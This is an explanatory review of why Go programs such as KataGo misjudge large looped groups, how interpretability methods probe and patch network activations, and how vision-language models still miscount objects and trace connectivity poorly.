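Wu estimates that fewer than 0.1 percent of natural games contain a large loop that isn't safe for some other reason. In top professional play, a notable case occurs only every few years and usually makes the Go news. When KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games from looped positions, its predictions for many of those positions changed dramatically within two months. This supports the idea that the network had seen too few loops, but its predictions would have changed whatever faulty rule it had learned.

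### Eyes and the two-headed dragon

Double counting could affect eyes as well as liberties. In comments on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023), an analysis of Leela Zero's network, Wu recommends studying eyes first. If the network adds the same partial eye each time a report goes around the loop, the total soon reaches two. In the training data, groups with two or more eyes almost always live, whatever surrounds them, so the network would rate the loop as completely safe. Overcounting liberties would have a less predictable effect, because a group with many liberties and no eyes can still die if the groups around it have two eyes each.

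Wu had noticed that Go programs had trouble with loops before anyone trained an adversary to exploit it. In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu recalls testing ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero a couple of years earlier and says programs of this type often misjudged a shape called the two-headed dragon.

The two eyes of a two-headed dragon look false. An eye is false if some of the stones around it connect to the rest of the group only through the eye itself. If the opponent threatens to capture those stones, the owner has to fill the eye to save them. In Go Magic's interview, Wu gives the rule of thumb that an eye is probably false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonally next to it.

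This rule fails on the two-headed dragon. In its simplest form, two chains make up a ring and meet at both eyes, so each chain has both eyes as liberties. An enemy stone in either eye would have no liberties and would capture nothing, because both chains would still have the other eye. The group is safe even though both of its eyes are false under the rule.

A network that relied on the diagonal rule would evaluate this living group as dead. KataGo makes the opposite mistake in the adversary's games, where it evaluates a dying group as safe. Counting eyes repeatedly around the ring might even give the right answer for a two-headed dragon by luck. As Wu points out in the forum thread, many loops that the faulty count gets wrong in theory are alive anyway, so training is even less likely to correct it. Since programs make mistakes in both directions, double counting probably does not explain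 all of their trouble with loops.

### What KataGo's inputs already tell it

KataGo's network does not have to count every liberty itself. Wu's paper on KataGo lists 18 yes-or-no facts that the network receives about each point on the board, several of which ordinary code works out in advance:

| Input | Number of facts per point |
|---|---|
| The stone's chain has exactly one, two or three liberties | 3 |
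| A ladder can capture the stone, now or one or two turns ago | 3 |
| A move here catches the opponent in a ladder | 1 |
| The point is in an area that is safe for one player even if that player always passes | 2 |

The other nine cover the edge of the board, the stones, recent moves and moves that the rule against repetition forbids. A ladder is a chase, often across the whole board, in which every move by the attacker threatens an immediate capture. When Wu removed the inputs in the table, along with two minor adjustments to how KataGo passes, training took about 1.55 times as long to reach the same strength.

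In a 2019 forum thread, *Some Questions about Lizzie/LZ*, Wu wrote that networks struggle to count the liberties of large groups, but that giving them the counts seemed to remove their blind spots about liberty shortages entirely. The adversary later showed that this was too optimistic for loops. Supplying the answer can also weaken a program's play. According to Wu, a program with ladder inputs handled common ladders almost perfectly but became worse at rare positions where a player should chase stones even though the ladder fails, because it examined the chase less.

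With these inputs, KataGo has to work out a chain's liberties itself only when there are four or more, which narrows the claim that it cannot count. The ring in the worked example has four. Once the opponent fills one of them, the inputs give the correct count at every stone in the ring.

KataGo's confidence nevertheless often stays high until one move before the capture. By then, the input must have marked the chain's last few liberties, so a wrong liberty count cannot easily explain the final part of the mistake, but a wrong eye count could. A chain with two eyes may have only two liberties and still be safe, like the seven black stones in the example at the bottom of the small board. If the network counted two eyes in the loop, a mark of two liberties would therefore be consistent with safety. Only a mark of one liberty would contradict that eye count, which would fit the sudden late change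 in KataGo's estimate.

What matters in a capturing race is also how many moves the opponent would realistically need to capture a group, which can differ from the group's literal number of liberties. In the comments on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Wu expects networks to count something closer to this number, called "fighting liberties". Suppose a group has two liberties, one of which is an eye, and the opponent has to connect some stones before safely filling the other. The capture takes three moves, so the group has three fighting liberties. The count can also depend on which enemy group it is racing against. Expert players use this idea without an exact definition, so no simple input could supply it. A network can therefore easily make mistakes even when it has the literal count.

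Leela Zero's network receives none of these aids, only the positions of the stones over the last eight turns and whose turn it is. It sometimes fails to detect that a large group has only one liberty left, and Wu concludes that such networks learn "heuristics on top of heuristics" instead of a general method. Both programs misjudge loops, so KataGo's hand-made inputs do not cause the problem, but they are not enough to prevent it.

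### Does attention help?

In 2023, Wu did not know whether a transformer would have the same weakness as a convolutional network. The vision transformer that Tseng and colleagues later trained also lost to attacks that used loops, and it misjudged looped positions even on boards as small as 11 by 11. The error therefore does not require convolution, though convolution could still make it more likely.

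ResTNet provides some evidence that it does. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024, published at IJCAI in 2025), Yan-Ru Ju, Tai-Lin Wu and colleagues mixed convolutional blocks with attention blocks. They used self-play to train several six-block networks for 9 by 9 Go, then tested each in 2,000 games against a set of KataGo networks. The network with only convolutional blocks won 54.6 percent of its games, and the one with only attention blocks won 39.9 percent. The best mixture, with an attention block after every two convolutional blocks, won 60.8 percent.

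For the full-size board, they trained two ten-block networks on a million games between strong human players. One was entirely convolutional, and the other had seven convolutional blocks and three attention blocks. They tested both on 24 games published by Wang and colleagues, each containing a loop.

In the first test, the networks predicted who would own the stones at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black. The mean squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the mixed one. Always answering 0, which favors neither player, would give an error of 1, and always predicting the wrong owner with full confidence would give 4. The convolutional network therefore did much worse than if it had always answered 0. The mixed network did no better on average, although this could come from a majority of good predictions and a minority of very bad ones.

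In the second test, the networks played the original adversary from 24 openings in which the loop was already on the board, with 30 games from each opening. The adversary's attack succeeded 70.44 percent of the time against the convolutional network and 23.91 percent against the mixed one. Attention also helped with ladders. Ju and colleagues trained a small extra output to predict whether the defender would escape, and its accuracy was 59.15 percent without attention and 80.01 percent with it.

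This is the best controlled evidence that a network's design affects how it handles loops, because both networks learned from the same games. But the adversary had trained against KataGo and did not adapt to either network. The vision transformer had also resisted the original adversary until that adversary trained further. ResTNet's 23.91 percent may therefore greatly understate how vulnerable it is to an opponent trained to beat it.

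### Self-play and rare examples

Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause. A program that trains only against itself always faces an opponent with the same strengths and blind spots. If both sides rate a loop as safe, neither is likely to attack it. The loop then survives, which seems to confirm the rating.

Ju and colleagues' convolutional network learned from human games and still lost most of the looped positions. This is evidence that programs can misjudge loops without self-play training, although the experiment was not designed to test this. The network was much smaller than KataGo's best networks, so general weakness may account for some of the losses.

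In the table comparing the programs, the entries for rare loops rely on Wu's estimate for natural games, since nobody reports how many such loops each program's training data contains.

| Program | Network | Trained by self-play | Loops rare in training | Trouble with loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Convolution | Yes | Yes | Severe |
| Vision transformer | Attention | Yes | Yes | Severe after the adversary adapts |
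| Ju and colleagues' baseline | Convolution | No | Yes | Severe |
| ResTNet | Both | No | Yes | Less severe, but no adapted adversary |
| KataGo, after hand-made examples | Convolution | Yes | Less so | Rare in ordinary play, severe against new attacks |

A shortage of examples is the only one of these causes present in every program that was never trained specifically on loops. It explains why training doesn't correct a faulty rule, but not why the network learns that rule. Wu's explanation for that relies on running totals being easier to learn than a method that keeps track of visited points. The vision transformer results suggest that running totals may also be easier for attention networks to learn, or that these networks may learn some other rule that fails on the same shapes.

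Several causes could also reinforce each other. In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, one reader imagines a network that cannot recognize loops in general. After losing to loops in the top left corner, it learns to guard against them there. The adversary then moves to the top right, where the network learns to guard against loops but forgets how to do so in the top left. This cycle could continue around the four corners forever. KataGo's training on hand-made positions only partly fits this explanation. New adversaries kept winning with variants of the attack, but KataGo continued to beat the original adversary, so it had not forgotten its earlier training.

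The broadest explanation, which Tseng and colleagues leave open, is that deep learning in general produces such errors. Their Go experiments cannot test this, because every strong program they could examine uses a deep network. The explanation would also need to be more specific to be useful. Small networks learned to trace paths and color regions fairly reliably when researchers chose the training examples well, so a deep network does not have to get loops wrong.

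### Does KataGo have the concept of a group?

The evidence best fits the explanation that KataGo learned a proxy rule, which agrees with the correct method in almost all natural games but fails on a particular kind of shape. A basic inability to represent loops is less likely, because the same type of network learned to judge most of them correctly after seeing more examples. KataGo also seems to leave some information unused, since its evaluation can remain wrong even when its input includes how few liberties the loop has.

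Tseng and colleagues' statement that the best programs "fail to represent" cyclic shapes is stronger than this evidence supports. A network could represent that a group forms a loop and still misjudge whether the group is safe.

Others drew broader conclusions about machine intelligence from the losses. In *Rumors of humanity's irrelevance may be premature*, a report for the *Financial Times*, Waters (2023) presented Kellin Pelrine's wins over KataGo as a sign of a fundamental flaw in deep learning. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had worked on the original attack, told the newspaper that people had been "far too hasty to ascribe superhuman levels of intelligence to machines" (quoted in Marcus, *David beats Go-liath*). Russell also said that these systems are limited by what they were trained on (Thubron, *Human Go player thoroughly beats AI after a computer program finds its weakness*).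 Marcus adds that "deep" refers to the number of layers in a network, not depth of understanding.

Russell's remark about training fits the evidence well, but it doesn't settle whether KataGo lacks the concept or has a slightly faulty version of it. According to *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo might almost have the right concepts, with one or two bugs that further training could remove, or it might have so many errors that a new adversary could always find another.

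In the discussion below the essay, readers connected this to the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that very different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts because those concepts are the natural way to divide up the world. One reader considered KataGo strong evidence against the hypothesis, because liberties are a clear concept in a game with simple rules, yet KataGo had learned something extremely close to that concept but not identical. Another replied that KataGo had almost learned the natural concept and only lacked robustness.

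Wu argued that the network could have learned either of two simple concepts. One is the set of all empty points next to a group, which is more elegant mathematically. The other is a running sum over the group's stones, corrected for empty points that touch the group from several sides. The sum is easier to compute, and ordinary games rarely distinguish the two because they contain so few large loops. On this view, the network learned the sum, which is a natural concept but fails on large loops.

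The two concepts agree more than 99.9 percent of the time in natural games. But they may disagree most of the time on large loops that nothing else makes safe, and an adversary can make sure the game reaches one.

A better test is whether fixing the error for one kind of loop also fixes it for others, as it should if KataGo had the right concept and a single bug. After KataGo was trained on known loops, new ones repeatedly still worked against it, even though human players find them all about equally easy to handle. In Go Magic's interview, Wu says the two-headed dragon also confuses people at first, but they usually understand it soon after someone explains it. Networks seem to need examples of many different variations before they become mostly correct.

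The comparison is slightly uneven, because a person receives an explanation in words and KataGo receives only positions and results. But the comparison still counts against the view that KataGo had one or two isolated bugs. The extra training may have taught it a better general rule that is still incomplete, or a collection of exceptions for particular kinds of loop. Both would produce the same wins and losses in many games, so we have to look at what the network computes to tell them apart.

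## What is found inside trained networks

The KataGo network that lost to the original adversary has 40 blocks, and after each one it stores 256 numbers for every point on the board. Anyone with a copy of the network can read all 3.7 million numbers, but they have no labels, so researchers need experiments to learn which of them, if any, concern loops or liberties.

### Probing, comparison and intervention

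A probe is a simple model that researchers train to predict a property of the input from a network's activations. To look for information about loops of stones in a Go network, they could run the network on thousands of positions, record the activations at one layer, and fit a weighted sum that separates positions with a looped group from positions without one. If the sum also works on new positions, the activations at that layer contain information about loops.

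The network may still not use that information. The stones on the board already determine whether there is a loop, so a powerful enough probe could work out the answer from any layer that preserves the position, even if the network never computes it. Researchers therefore keep probes simple and compare their accuracy with a control. But a simple probe can still pick up information that no later layer uses, or a property that usually accompanies loops, such as group size.

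Researchers can also compare a network's activations on two inputs that differ in one way. The first layer where the activations differ may show where the network responds to the change, although the difference could be only a side effect.

Interventions directly test whether a network uses the information it stores. Researchers change some of the network's activations partway through a run and let the later layers continue from there. Ablation removes activations, usually by setting them to zero, and patching replaces them with activations from another input. If swapping one stored count for another changes the output in the way the new count should, the network uses that count, at least on the inputs tested. Any large disturbance can change an output, so good experiments also make random changes of the same size for comparison.

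### Two channels that respond to loops

To look for the source of KataGo's mistakes, Wang and colleagues compared a position from a real game with a copy in which they had changed the color of one stone in a looped group, opening the loop. The change did not affect any group's safety or liberties, or the best next move, and it altered the score by at most one point. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently.

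The activations on the two positions first differed sharply at layer 26, where two or three of the 256 channels differed across the whole board. The difference was clearest in two channels labeled M4 and K15. The same two channels stood out when the researchers repeated the comparison on a position they had built by hand. As a control, they moved a stone in a position where the loop was already broken, and neither channel showed anything unusual, so the channels respond to the loop and not to just any moved stone.

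The researchers also ran a later version of KataGo, which had trained on loops from the adversary's games, on the looped position from the real game. Switching to this version changed the activations in these channels in much the same way as cutting the loop does. This links the channels to the mistake, but the two versions already differed markedly by about layer 21, so Wang and colleagues warn that the mistake may not begin at layer 26.

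By layer 26, the convolutions can carry information 52 points, far enough to go around many loops. The timing is compatible with the double-counting hypothesis, but also with many other explanations. For example, a signal that covers the whole board might reflect KataGo's estimate of who is winning. The two channels differed less in another pair of positions, where the looped group was safe anyway, which would also fit this explanation. Wang and colleagues suggest the channels as a target for interventions but did not try changing them.

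### How Leela Zero reads ladders

Researchers have carried out such an intervention on Leela Zero to study ladders, which are chases that run diagonally and normally end in a capture at the edge of the board. The defender usually escapes if one of their stones, called a ladder breaker, lies in the ladder's path. A ladder breaker can be far from where the ladder starts.

The study in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* used 50 pairs of boards that differed only in whether they contained a ladder breaker. Even without KataGo's ladder inputs, Leela Zero's policy output gave the move that continues the ladder an average probability of 39.7 percent without a breaker and 3.4 percent with one (both averages are of logarithms). The researchers then ran the network on a board without a breaker and patched in activations from the matching board with one. They measured the effect of each patch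 as

$$\frac{\log p_{\text{patched}} - \log p_{\text{no breaker}}}{\log p_{\text{breaker}} - \log p_{\text{no breaker}}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the ladder move. The effect is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it has the same effect as a real breaker.

Patching channel 118 alone in the first five layers had an effect of 79.9 percent, enough to lower the move's probability from about 40 to about 6 percent. The next most important channel had an effect of 15.7 percent. The signal also appears almost as early as it could. Information travels two points per layer, and in one example it takes at least four layers to get from the breaker to the start of the ladder.

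Channel 118 seems to respond to a stone in the path of a possible ladder, and other parts of the network must determine whether there is a ladder at all. In a further test, the researchers moved one black stone so that there was no longer a ladder, and the policy changed completely while channel 118 stayed almost the same. The channel also covers only one of the four diagonal directions, and similar channels seem to handle the others. How the network computes the signal is still largely unclear. The researchers found 154 combinations of layer and channel that contribute to it, but patching through these alone had an effect of only 31.5 percent.

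Liberties would be harder to study than ladders, because a ladder follows a predictable diagonal while a chain can take any shape. If networks count "fighting liberties", as Wu suggests, a probe trained on the literal number of liberties might also miss the quantity that the network computes, or find only something that correlates with it.

No published study seems to have traced how a Go network counts liberties or eyes around a loop. Recent work on game networks has looked at other concepts. For example, *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that the parts of a chess network that matter most for knight forks lie in deeper layers at higher skill levels.

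The closest work on connectivity concerns Hex, a game won by the first player to join two opposite sides of the board with an unbroken chain. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) probed an AlphaZero-style program on a 9 by 9 board for nine patterns that players learn. One is the bridge, in which two pieces share two empty neighboring cells. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the player can fill the other to connect the pieces. As a control, they trained the same kind of probe on boards whose cells they had shuffled in the same way each time, which kept all the information but destroyed its meaning in Hex. The probes did better on the network's activations than on the shuffled boards.

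Lovering and colleagues note that a network may encode a pattern without using it, so they also built positions that the program would lose unless it responded correctly. By the end of training, it could use every pattern that helps to connect pieces. The search found the right responses earlier in training than the network did alone. The study did not change any activations, so it does not show that the information found by the probes produced the correct moves. The patterns are also small, so a network could recognize them without being able to follow a long chain.

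### Adding numbers by rotation

The clearest case of a network learning a general rule comes from wrap-around arithmetic. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example 55 + 71 = 13, where the fixed number is 113 and the ordinary sum, 126, leaves a remainder of 13. The transformers received only examples like this one, not the rule itself.

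The network learned to treat each number as a rotation. A full turn is 113 equal steps, and each number $a$ corresponds to a turn of $a$ steps. Then 55 is a turn of 175.2 degrees and 71 is a turn of 226.2 degrees. Together they make 401.4 degrees, which is one full turn plus 41.4 degrees, the angle for 13. Because a full turn ends where it began, adding the rotations wraps around at 113 without a separate step.

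The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines two angles with identities such as

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, it then tests every possible answer $c$ by undoing a rotation of $c$ steps and measuring how close the result is to no rotation at all. In simplified form, the score is

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}$$

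where each $k$ is a different speed of rotation. One speed is not enough in practice. With $k = 1$, the right answer, 13, scores 1 and the wrong answer 14 scores 0.998, so a little noise could reverse them. With $k = 40$, the answer 14 scores −0.61. Adding the two speeds together gives 2 for the right answer and 0.39 for 14. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), Nanda and colleagues found between three and eight speeds in their networks.

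Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by examining the weights and activations and by ablating particular speeds. They also used it to explain grokking, a puzzling delay in which the network soon got all its training examples right but kept failing on new sums until its accuracy on those rose sharply much later. The change inside the network was gradual. It first memorized its examples, then the rotation method slowly grew stronger, and finally the memorized answers faded. For much of this time, the test scores gave little sign that the network was learning a general rule.

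Networks that solve the same sums can work differently inside. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a simple two-layer network's random starting weights determine which speeds it learns to use. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* cites earlier work in which different training settings led to different methods. So we can't tell from a perfect score which method a network has learned.

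### How a language model measures a line of text

Modular addition is an artificial task, and the networks that learned it did nothing else. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies counting in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older general-purpose language model from Anthropic. Many documents limit the width of their lines, so a model that predicts their text has to predict where each line ends.

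In one example, no line is longer than 50 characters, and the current line has reached 42 with the words "also called". If the next word is "tin", the line grows to 46 characters and the word fits. If it is "aluminum", the line would reach 51, so the model should start a new line. The model receives the text as a series of tokens, with no indication of how many characters each contains, and it has to infer the width limit from earlier lines. On test passages with widths from 15 to 150 characters, by the third line it placed the line breaks correctly with high probability.

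Gurnee and colleagues found that the model stores the number of characters in the current line as a position on a curve. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 trace a twisting path, and six dimensions capture 95 percent of their variation. A weighted sum of the activations after an early layer also predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, where 1 is perfect, but this close fit does not mean that the model stores the count along a single direction. The curve is a compromise between a straight line, which would require very large values to keep 150 counts far enough apart, and a separate dimension for every count, which would use up 150 dimensions.

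The curved shape also lets the model compare two counts. The model stores the width of the previous line at the line break that ended it. Certain attention heads, the units of an attention layer, rotate the curve for the current count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. The match is therefore strongest when the current line is almost full, and the head then attends to the earlier line break. One such head cannot distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different offsets can together measure the remaining space accurately. Near the end of the network, the remaining space and the length of the next word are represented along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't.

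The character count is an estimate. Attention heads in the first layer estimate the number of tokens since the last line break, multiply it by an average of about four characters per token, and correct for tokens that are longer or shorter than usual. Heads in the next layer refine the result. Probes trained on the early activations still had a typical error of about five characters.

Gurnee and colleagues confirmed that the model uses this curve. Removing its dimensions made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. In the "aluminum" example, they replaced the average activations for 42 characters with those for other counts, and the model's tendency to break the line changed accordingly, even when they changed only the six dimensions of the curve.

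Knowing the mechanism also helped the researchers find inputs that break it. Some of the heads involved in counting also respond to "@@", which appears in records of code changes and can mark a new place to start counting. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" example, without changing the line's length, drew the heads' attention away from the earlier line break and disrupted the prediction. The researchers tried 180 two-character strings. Most had only a moderate effect, and the few that strongly disrupted the prediction were mostly related to code. The model's method works well on ordinary text, but it includes a rule about "@@" that applies only in certain documents.

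### Taxi routes and the map behind them

A network can also perform well on a task while seeming to lack a coherent model of it. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "southwest". The transformers never received the street map, which had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Some trained on shortest routes, some on shortest routes through a map with slightly altered distances, and some on random walks.

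Almost every turn the transformers predicted was legal, but legality is a weak test. Vafa and colleagues illustrate why with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns of 1,000 spaces each. A program that picks columns at random, without keeping track of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions.

They therefore designed two stricter tests. The compression test uses two routes that lead to the same intersection, with the same destination. The same continuations are legal after both routes, so a model should accept the same ones. A model accepts a continuation if it gives every turn in it a probability above 1 percent. The distinction test uses routes that lead to different situations and looks at continuations that are legal after one but not the other. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model distinguishes correctly, and precision is the share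 of the model's own distinctions that are correct.

The table also includes a probe for the current intersection and a detour test, in which the researchers replaced some of the model's turns with random legal ones. The detour columns show how many routes remained valid to the end.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Probe accuracy | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid with 10% detours | Valid with 75% detours |
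|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered distances | about 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% | 74% |

Without detours, the model trained on shortest routes produced a valid route 99 percent of the time and the true shortest route 97 percent of the time. Detours at 1 percent of its turns reduced valid routes to 69 percent.

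Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a street map from each model's routes. Even the random-walk model's map contained streets that ran in impossible directions or would have needed flyovers to cross other streets. When they added errors to routes from the true map at the same rate as the model's, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real Manhattan. They concluded that occasional errors in following a correct map could not explain the model's results.

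In a follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested what models fall back on when they learn a new task from a few examples. They trained a transformer to predict the orbits of planets, which it did with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, and then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. The formulas that best described its force predictions were nonsensical and varied from one sample of solar systems to another. In Othello, models that they trained to reconstruct the board often produced a wrong board that still had the right set of legal moves. Vafa and colleagues suggest that training to predict the next move leads models to group different positions that allow the same moves.

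Neither study changed the models' activations. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, did this for the taxi models and, unlike those studies, concluded that the model trained on random walks has an accurate map and uses it. They found a separate direction in its activations for nearly every intersection, and could read off the taxi's position with at least 90 percent accuracy at 99.6 percent of intersections. They then edited the activations to move the taxi's represented position to another intersection, one step from the destination. In 93 percent of 200 test cases, the model chose the turn that was correct from the new position. It never chose that turn without an edit, and chose it in only 8 percent of cases when the edit used random intersections.

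Its mistakes come from losing track of where it is on that map. The directions for more than 4,500 intersections share a few hundred dimensions, so they overlap. If the signal for the current intersection is weak, the signal for another can be stronger, and the model may choose a turn that is legal only there. Confusing two intersections is often harmless, because those with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions, a grouping that Vafa and colleagues had criticized.

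The position signal becomes especially weak when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 from its destination. Such positions make up 0.1 percent of those in ordinary routes but 5.4 percent of those in the test used to reconstruct the map. The compression test also seems to penalize long, unusual routes. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes from that test and found that the model represented the correct shared intersection for both routes in every pair, including 94 pairs on which it failed the test. When they strengthened the correct position signal after every move, success with detours rose from 63.1 to 71.9 percent, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. Neither score became perfect, so the position signal may not be the only problem.

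In the two models trained on shortest routes, however, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read the position at only 12.7 percent and 17.1 percent of intersections by the same measure, so the original conclusion largely holds for these models. The earlier probes had scored above 90 percent on them, but that figure is an average over positions in the routes and may have hidden failures at less common intersections.

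The training routes affected the map most, but the network's shape also affected how reliably it navigated. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that adding layers helped substantially on the taxi task, while widening the network made little difference. Beckmann and colleagues confirmed that a narrower network with the same number of layers lost its place about a third as often as the large random-walk model.

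### What inspection adds to tests of behavior

All the taxi models scored poorly on the compression test, but for different reasons that would need different remedies. A model with no reliable map needs more varied routes, while one that has the map but loses track of its position needs training far from its destination or a stronger position signal. Tests of behavior can suggest which explanation is more likely, as the detours did, but establishing that the random-walk model was using an accurate map required interventions.

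Inspection can also show where to look for failures, as it did with "@@". In Go, by contrast, an adversary found the loops before anyone looked for them inside the network. Searching for failures does not require guessing which concept is faulty.

Probing requires researchers to guess what a network represents. Gurnee and colleagues made little progress with probes at first because they were looking for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly. They succeeded with an automatic method that breaks activations down into recurring features without researchers specifying what to look for. A probe for "loop" in KataGo could also fail if the network tracks something slightly different. Even a successful intervention is evidence only about the inputs that researchers tried, such as ladders in one direction.

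An accurate internal representation does not guarantee good behavior either. The random-walk model made an illegal turn in 8.5 percent of routes in the test used to reconstruct its map, though a developer who had inspected only the map might have expected almost none.

One experiment still missing for KataGo is to take the activations of channels M4 and K15 from a position with the loop cut and patch them into the same position with the loop closed. If that corrected KataGo's evaluation, researchers could repeat it on the different loops that later adversaries used. A single edit that worked on all of them would point to one shared error. If each kind of loop needed a different edit, this would suggest that KataGo has learned a collection of separate rules and that training on more examples mostly adds more rules.

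## Counting and tracing in general-purpose models

General-purpose AI models now prove major theorems. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) lists recent results that include formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in the proof-checking language Lean. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a new record on the mathematics index run by Epoch AI, a research organization.

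Models of this kind still miscount objects in pictures and lose track of lines that people follow easily. These mistakes resemble KataGo's, but a Go program receives the exact contents of every point on the board, while a general-purpose model must first extract this information from the picture. Most vision-language models, which accept both pictures and text, use a separate network called an encoder to turn the picture into a series of lists of numbers. The language model then processes these lists like text tokens and cannot recover details that the encoder leaves out.

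### Three tests from 2024 and 2025

Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024), in *Vision language models are blind*, gave four leading models seven simple tasks with lines, circles, squares and letters. In one task, the models had to count the single-colored routes between two of the four stations on a simplified subway map. They were right 48.9 percent of the time on average, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing. They counted the crossings between two lines correctly 56.8 percent of the time, although the answer was always zero, one or two. Across all the tasks they averaged 58.1 percent, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 77.8 percent. The expected human score was 100 percent. Most models improved when the researchers put more space between the shapes or letters, some to nearly 100 percent.

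*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can count the changed parts of familiar things, such as the stripes in an Adidas-style logo with four stripes instead of three, the legs of a three-legged chicken, or the lines of a Go board with one added or removed. Five leading models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered pictures they averaged 17.05 percent, and about three quarters of their answers gave the familiar number. Yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, where guessing gives 50 percent, raised that average. On the other six kinds of picture, the models averaged about 11 percent, and none ever counted the lines of an altered Go board correctly. People with limited time to look scored between about 45 and 96 percent.

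Answering with the usual number of legs is a clear case of a proxy rule. It gives the right answer for nearly every chicken in the training data and fails only when someone adds a leg. Vo and colleagues later tested GPT-5, which scored 30.7 percent overall and 84.7 percent at counting chess pieces, but only 4.8 percent at counting legs.

A third test, *TopoPerception* (Zhou, Zheng and Zhao, 2025), removes this kind of clue. Every picture is an abstract maze-like pattern, and the question is always which of five descriptions fits the picture's topology, meaning properties such as connectivity and the number of holes. Three of the descriptions are each correct for a third of the pictures, and the other two are always wrong. At the easiest level, where pictures are 29 by 29 pixels, seven models scored between 12 and 33.3 percent. Random guessing would score 20 percent, and always choosing the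 same one of the three descriptions that can be correct would score 33.3 percent. The study reports no human score.

Zhou and colleagues found that each model chose the five options in nearly the same proportions whatever the picture showed. They also report that models with stronger reasoning did worse, and suggest that reasoning in words may interfere with perception. Their data provide little evidence about this, because when a model's answers hardly depend on the picture, its score reflects which options it tends to choose. OpenAI's o3 had the lowest score because it very often chose an option that was always wrong.

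### Which failures are gone

Newer models count separate objects much better. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) measured how many objects a model can count before its accuracy drops below 80 percent. The limit was 3 for Grok 4.20 and 20 for Claude Sonnet 5, while the two strongest Gemini models were still at or near 80 percent with 60 objects. In *Diagnosing the Reference Gap* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 gave the correct total in 193 of 200 simple scenes with up to 50 shapes. Photographs are harder, and even the strongest models in *Give the Model a Finger* were right only about 20 percent of the time when a photograph contained 61 to 80 objects.

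Connectivity in small, clean pictures is also largely solved. *Seeing vs. Counting* asked models for the number of components and the Euler number of black-and-white pictures from 6 by 6 to 12 by 12 cells. Gemini 3.8 Flash got all 80 questions in the main set right, even at its lowest reasoning setting. Minsky and Papert proved that small detectors can compute the Euler number but not the number of components, but this difference did not affect the model's accuracy at these sizes. However, the pictures are simpler than TopoPerception's mazes, and their printed row and column numbers make them easier to copy out.

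Other recent tests use more realistic pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* contains 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026) includes a set of counting tasks. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, a model draws an apartment's floor plan from about 20 photographs, and the score depends on whether the plan connects the right rooms. Scores run from 0 for a random plan to 1 for a perfect one.

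*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) presents the hardest test. Its 17 tasks have five pictures each and include counting connected components, tracing a path through a maze and counting the closed loops in a tangle of ropes. A program first draws each puzzle, so the researchers know the right answer, and an image generator then turns the drawing into a realistic scene.

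| Test | Model | Model's score | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components and Euler number in small pictures | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | Not given |
| Easy questions, single attempt | GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | Not given |
| Easy questions, single attempt | Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | Not given |
| Counting tasks in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* | GPT-6 Astra | 82.7 | 94.0 |
| Counting tasks in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* | Claude Fable 5 | 69.6 | 94.0 |
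| Room connections in floor plans | Gemini 4 Carbon | 0.586 | 0.586 |
| Zhang and colleagues' 17 tasks, no tools | GPT-5.5 | 10.6% | 96.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues' 17 tasks, no tools | Claude Fable 5 | 3.5% | 96.1% |
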